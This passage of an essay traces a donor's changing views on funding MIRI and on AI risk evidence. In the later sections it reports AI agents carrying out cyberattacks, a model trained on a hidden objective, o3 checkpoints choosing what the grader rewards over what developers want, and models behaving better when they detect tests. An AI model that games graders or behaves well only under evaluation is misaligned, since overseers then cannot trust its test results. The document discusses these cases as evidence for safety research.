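Soares's most interesting objection was to the claim that MIRI had no feedback. When Kolmogorov was looking for a formal theory of probability, he could check whether each attempt captured the properties he wanted, and a theorem either holds or does not. MIRI was looking in the same way for a formal theory of "logical uncertainty", or how to reason about mathematical claims before working out whether they are true.

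This is real feedback, and it can come faster than a survey of malaria nets. But a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, not that those assumptions will fit a future AI, that developers will use the result, or that using it will make anyone safer.

One defender of MIRI's research conceded part of this when discussing the Löb problem, the difficulty of getting an AI that relies on proofs to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. The commenter wrote that it was neither obvious nor certain that working on the problem brought Friendly AI closer, but that the work was still worthwhile because precise problems are rare and researchers learn more when they can tell whether a proof works.

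A correct theorem could even do harm. A participant in the 2015 session asked how Soares knew that MIRI's ideas would not help others build a dangerous AI. Soares acknowledged that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. He was willing to accept that because he preferred ten years of work on solid foundations to 19 years of hacks followed by one year of patches. That may have been a sensible choice, but a mathematical proof could not show that it was.

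The figures that MIRI tracked could not either. Soares listed papers, forum posts, conferences, workshop participants and the size of the research team. He also tracked progress on the core technical problems, but called that measure "very fuzzy".

### What Hurford changed

By then Hurford had long since revised his position. In his first follow-up post, in 2013, he said "proven" was a matter of degree. Researchers had tested malaria nets in 23 randomised trials, but even the nets charity had some weaknesses. Like Karnofsky, he wanted donors to start out sceptical, and he proposed ways for less proven organisations to supply evidence that might persuade them.

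One example was advertising that encourages people to eat less meat. Estimates of the cost of preventing a year of suffering on a factory farm ranged from $0.02 to $65.92. Hurford said he would start donating if about three more studies, with control groups and longer follow-up, still found that at least 1% of people changed their diets. Another example was 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, which could accept or reject suitable applicants at random and compare the two groups' careers a year or two later.

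MIRI was harder to test because the problem it worked on was so distant. Hurford suggested that it measure whether it was influencing AI researchers and ask independent experts to review its work, though he did not know MIRI well enough to be sure these were good ideas. Donors could have learned something from both tests, but a persuasive organisation might easily pass the test of influence even if its plan was mistaken.

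Readers objected that this approach favoured causes with quick, measurable results. One argued that the preference for proven opportunities was itself highly speculative, because a few people pursuing promising but unproven ideas had produced a large share of scientific progress.

In a second follow-up, Hurford stopped looking for a threshold of proof and said he had been wasting his time on it. He now accepted expected value estimates for speculative causes, as long as the people making them stayed sceptical of themselves and kept trying to measure their results. His main message was now that very uncertain donors should explore before they exploit.

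He also stopped arguing that he should give to the malaria nets charity. It already had a lot of money, and he now thought all his donations should go towards finding out what works. He would save until good opportunities came up. He had also underestimated two practical points:

- Information has a cost. A 24th trial of nets might teach researchers something, but not enough to be worth the price.
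- Organisations produce useful information just by doing their normal work, which made it more reasonable to fund speculative causes so that they could keep operating and grow.

The second point considerably weakened his case against donating to MIRI. But he still expected most impressive estimates to shrink and thought good chances to buy information were hard to find. When a reader asked whether he should now value the Future of Humanity Institute more highly, Hurford said that was less clear, because he knew how GiveWell planned to achieve and demonstrate progress but did not know this about the institute. He added that he did not require a randomised trial before trusting a project.

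Hurford's last clarification came in 2015, below Soares's answer. The commenter John Maxwell pointed out that the smallpox vaccine was the first vaccine, and so highly unproven, yet by one estimate it had saved more than half a billion lives. He asked whether effective altruists would have told Edward Jenner to work on something else. Maxwell accepted that research can also do harm, but did not think this justified ignoring research.

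Hurford replied that he regretted talking mainly about what was "unproven". He had meant to favour work with tight feedback loops and an experimental approach. Jenner's smallpox vaccine was unproven when he began, but it meets that standard because he could find out within a few months whether it seemed to work. In 1796 he gave a boy cowpox, exposed him to smallpox some weeks later, and saw that the boy did not fall ill.

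Hurford thought MIRI fitted the revised description in some ways and not in others. He was particularly excited about AI Impacts, a blog that studied evidence about the future of AI. Another reader suggested that MIRI's mathematics had tight feedback without being experimental, since its researchers advanced by proving theorems. Experiments would have required an advanced AI, and MIRI had none "to poke at", as Soares said in the same session.

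## Hurford's move to AI work and the evidence since 2013

By the end of 2013 Hurford had almost stopped donating. In *Where I'm giving and why* (2013), he wrote that he did not know which causes were best. He planned to set aside 20% of his income and spend very little of it until he found reliable ways to learn from giving. MIRI was one of several organisations he was watching, and he could imagine giving them significant amounts. But he did not yet know how they checked their progress, and he worried about "spinning in circles, especially with theoretical work".

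### From saving to AI policy

Hurford, now Wildeford, worked as a data scientist for five years and in 2018 co-founded Rethink Priorities, which does research for foundations and charities on subjects such as animal welfare, global health and AI. He moved gradually towards AI policy. In 2022 he was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about prizes, nuclear war and criticisms of effective altruism. In August 2024 he posted a reading list on policy for AI agents, and by then he was working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank he had co-founded. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks support from both US parties for policies to prepare the country for superintelligence.

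The best record of his views in between is Wildeford's *AMA* (2023), an "ask me anything" thread from July of that year. He called AI risk an urgent and large threat even compared with other existential risks, and said that work on it was surprisingly underfunded, which he had not thought a year earlier. Asked where he would donate outside his own organisation, he ranked three AI policy groups first:

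- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, because it had good connections in Britain just as the government was preparing an AI summit
- The Future Society, for its work on the European Union's AI Act
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he thought might do the best work of all, though he doubted that it needed much more money

The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals, came fourth. He gave each of them $1,000.

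These reasons concern position, timing and competence, and none is a measured result. Wildeford also said he was relying on a lot of confidential information, so a donor could not have checked the list. In 2013 he had complained that charities shared too little for donors to learn from them. He acknowledged that the ranking was off the cuff and that he felt "a lot of cluelessness" about how to compare causes.

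The impact of Hurford's own organisation, Rethink Priorities, was also hard to measure. When a reader asked how much grant money it had influenced, he had no figure, because its advice was only one input to each decision, it sometimes made a grant less likely, and some of its research took years to lead to any grants. It spent about $6.8 million on its core programmes in 2022 and produced more than 100 pieces of work, but he called counting outputs a "vanity metric".

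In the same thread he tentatively put the odds that an AI would be able to cause an existential catastrophe by itself at 5% before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. He now seems to expect this much sooner, since one of his recent posts is titled *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*.

He is still less pessimistic than MIRI. In September 2025 his newsletter, *The Power Law*, published *If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?*, an essay about a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) reports that Wildeford found the book's central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting down AI development. Wildeford was very optimistic about the future people could create with superintelligence, but he wanted "a healthy dose of paranoia"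 and thought the world had too little of it. In a 2026 Future of Life Institute interview, *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, he argued that AI is neither a financial bubble nor a technology like any other.

### The question he has not answered

In October 2024 a reader, Spencer Ericson, commented on the 2013 essay to ask when and why Wildeford had become more supportive of existential risk research. He had gone through Wildeford's later posts and could not find a clear point where this happened. Copies of the page from June and August 2026 contain no reply, and there seems to be no published explanation elsewhere. In the 2023 thread Wildeford gave his reasons for putting AI first by then, but he did not make clear what had become of his objection about feedback.

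Two other people who had raised that objection did explain why they changed their minds, though their reasons may not be Hurford's.

Karnofsky had made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy by 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he used to assume that an important topic would have experts, and that if those experts ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

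The response to *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, surprised Karnofsky most. He thought the book's message was very similar to MIRI's and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. But it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

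That was a fair test of his belief about the experts, but not of whether a grant could make AI safer. So he also needed a reason to fund work whose results he might never see, and he found one in history. GiveWell's staff had looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and many seemed to have involved much less trial and error than he expected. Institutions such as Bell Labs and DARPA, the American defence research agency, had produced great value through long-term bets with little competition or accountability.

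A list of successes doesn't show how often such bets fail. Karnofsky considered this problem but doubted that it explained everything, because a handful of the largest foundations had so many of the successes. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and that donors with little time could very reasonably stay with GiveWell's charities.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer known among effective altruists for giving away much of his income, told a conference in 2015 that MIRI might prove its theorems and win mathematicians' respect without finding out that it had chosen the wrong mathematics. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) concluded that he had been mostly wrong about existential risk as a whole. He had divided charitable work into finding out what to do and doing it, and existential risk had seemed a weak cause because nobody knew what to do about it. He now thought this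 ignorance was a good reason to fund research, which would probably find better projects than the best ones in global poverty.

This bears on the exception Hurford made for donations that teach donors something. Hurford thought such opportunities were rare, while Kaufman came to think that the whole field of existential risk had been one. The argument works only if the research teaches people what to do, and Kaufman's main evidence that it had was a list of practical projects for preventing pandemics. On AI, he cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and others that described safety problems researchers could study in ordinary machine learning systems. He did not tell donors to switch, and he thought that by 2022 the best projects were short of people rather than money.

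### Systems to experiment on

Researchers now have the advanced AI systems that MIRI lacked in 2015, and they have learned some lessons from accidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed company experiments with unreleased models that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the US. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions another attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents.

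In 2013 a donor had only arguments that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes, but now there are cases of it. These show that the danger is real in a mild form, though we can't estimate the odds of extinction from them. They also aren't evidence that any particular remedy works, just as a rise in malaria cases would not show that bed nets work.

Experiments can show whether a safety technique works. In a "blind auditing game", researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not.

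In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did.

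Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave better than usual when it detects one. As an invented example, suppose a developer's old model breaks the rules in 40% of tests and its new model in only 4%. This apparent tenfold improvement could occur even if the new model behaves no better outside the tests. It would score 4% if it detected 90% of the tests and never broke the rules in those, but broke them in 40% of the rest.

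In global health, a separate study was enough to show that use of the chlorine dispensers had been overstated, but a second test of an AI model helps much less if the model can recognise tests in general.

Even imperfect tests could improve decisions. A developer could hold back a model that did badly and see whether the next version did better on the same tests. Hurford thought speculative causes lacked this kind of correction. But the developer still would not learn whether the first model, if released, would have caused serious harm or merely annoyed its users.

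### From test results to a lower risk

Suppose a donor pays for an experiment like the auditing game. To count this as reducing the risk of extinction, the donor would also have to believe that nobody else would have done similar work, that companies will train their models differently because of the experiment, and that the change will still help when models are far more capable.

Some effective altruists doubt the first of these, arguing that companies would do much of this research anyway because customers want reliable AI. Defenders of the field reply that its early work trained people, staffed government institutes and started independent testing groups sooner than would otherwise have happened. They add that AI has not yet been capable of causing a catastrophe, so there has been none to prevent. That is reasonable, but it leaves donors relying on signs of activity and influence, some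 of which MIRI could already offer in 2013.

Policy work has the same gap. Wildeford supports American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, partly as a route to an eventual pause in AI development. He argues on his forum profile that China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so the United States should give up its advantage in chips only as part of an agreement. He answers the objection that the controls damage trust by arguing that most of the diplomatic damage has already been done, because America has restricted sales since October 2022, and that easing the controls would not restore the trust.

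People can check parts of this argument by estimating how many chips China has and asking whether its companies are struggling. Wildeford points out that the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has named the controls as its biggest barrier. But the step from fewer chips to a pause rests on what Wildeford calls "basic negotiation theory". His first example of an unreliable plan in 2013, exchange programmes meant to prevent a nuclear war, also concerned relations between the US and China. The early steps of the chip controls plan have better evidence behind them than the exchange programmes did, but its last step is just as hard to test.

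### What a forecasting record can show

Wildeford does have a track record as a forecaster. According to his MATS biography, he ranks in the top 20 on Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores people's probabilities against what happens. His predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were also close, although he expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Forecasting gives him the regular practice and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts needed, which is a good reason to take his short-term predictions about AI seriously.

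A good forecasting record is a weaker reason to trust someone's estimate of a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.99^20, or about 82%, for the first forecaster and 0.999^20, or about 98%, for the second. Twenty quiet years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2, even though the estimates differ tenfold. Wildeford called a September 2025 post on his forecasting strategy *"Nothing Ever Happens"*. Betting on the status quo scores well on most questions but fails badly when a rare disaster happens.

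### MIRI's verdict on itself

MIRI eventually judged its own research more harshly than many of its critics had. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals people intend. He posted this on April Fools' Day, but MIRI's later decisions were consistent with it. In January 2024 the institute said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

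This partly supports Soares's 2015 claim that MIRI had feedback, because its researchers could tell they were not getting far enough and said so publicly. But they took three years to conclude this about the later programme, and donors could not get their money back. MIRI's limited progress also makes the "medium probability" of success that Yudkowsky had claimed by 2013 look much too high.

Soares, now MIRI's president, and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the work altogether. A review in Lawfare quotes their claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argued for an international ban and said that people would get no second try. If he is right, tests on today's models are less useful than they appear,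 because people could not try again after the first failure that matters. Researchers who trust the tests more have to assume that stronger systems will be similar enough to present ones for the lessons to apply. MIRI's new plan also has a feedback problem, because if humanity survived under a ban, nobody could tell whether the ban had been needed.

Critics of the book have repeated several of the doubts from 2013. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose review Mowshowitz discusses, agrees that AI might go rogue and that nobody has solved alignment. But he says the book's takeover story depends on so many unlikely events that it is very improbable, which is Hurford's point about plans with ten steps. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries several routes and keeps backups, so it does not need every step to work.

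Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, objects to the idea that any book which gets people worried about AI must be useful. She argues that slightly different accounts of how AI might take over call for quite different research and policies. This is a problem for donors as well, because a campaign can persuade governments to act but lead them to do the wrong thing.

The warnings could even have caused harm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building highly capable AI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had his own reasons to say so, and others might have founded similar companies anyway. But if he was even partly right, some people who donated to MIRI to make AI safer helped start the AI race they feared.
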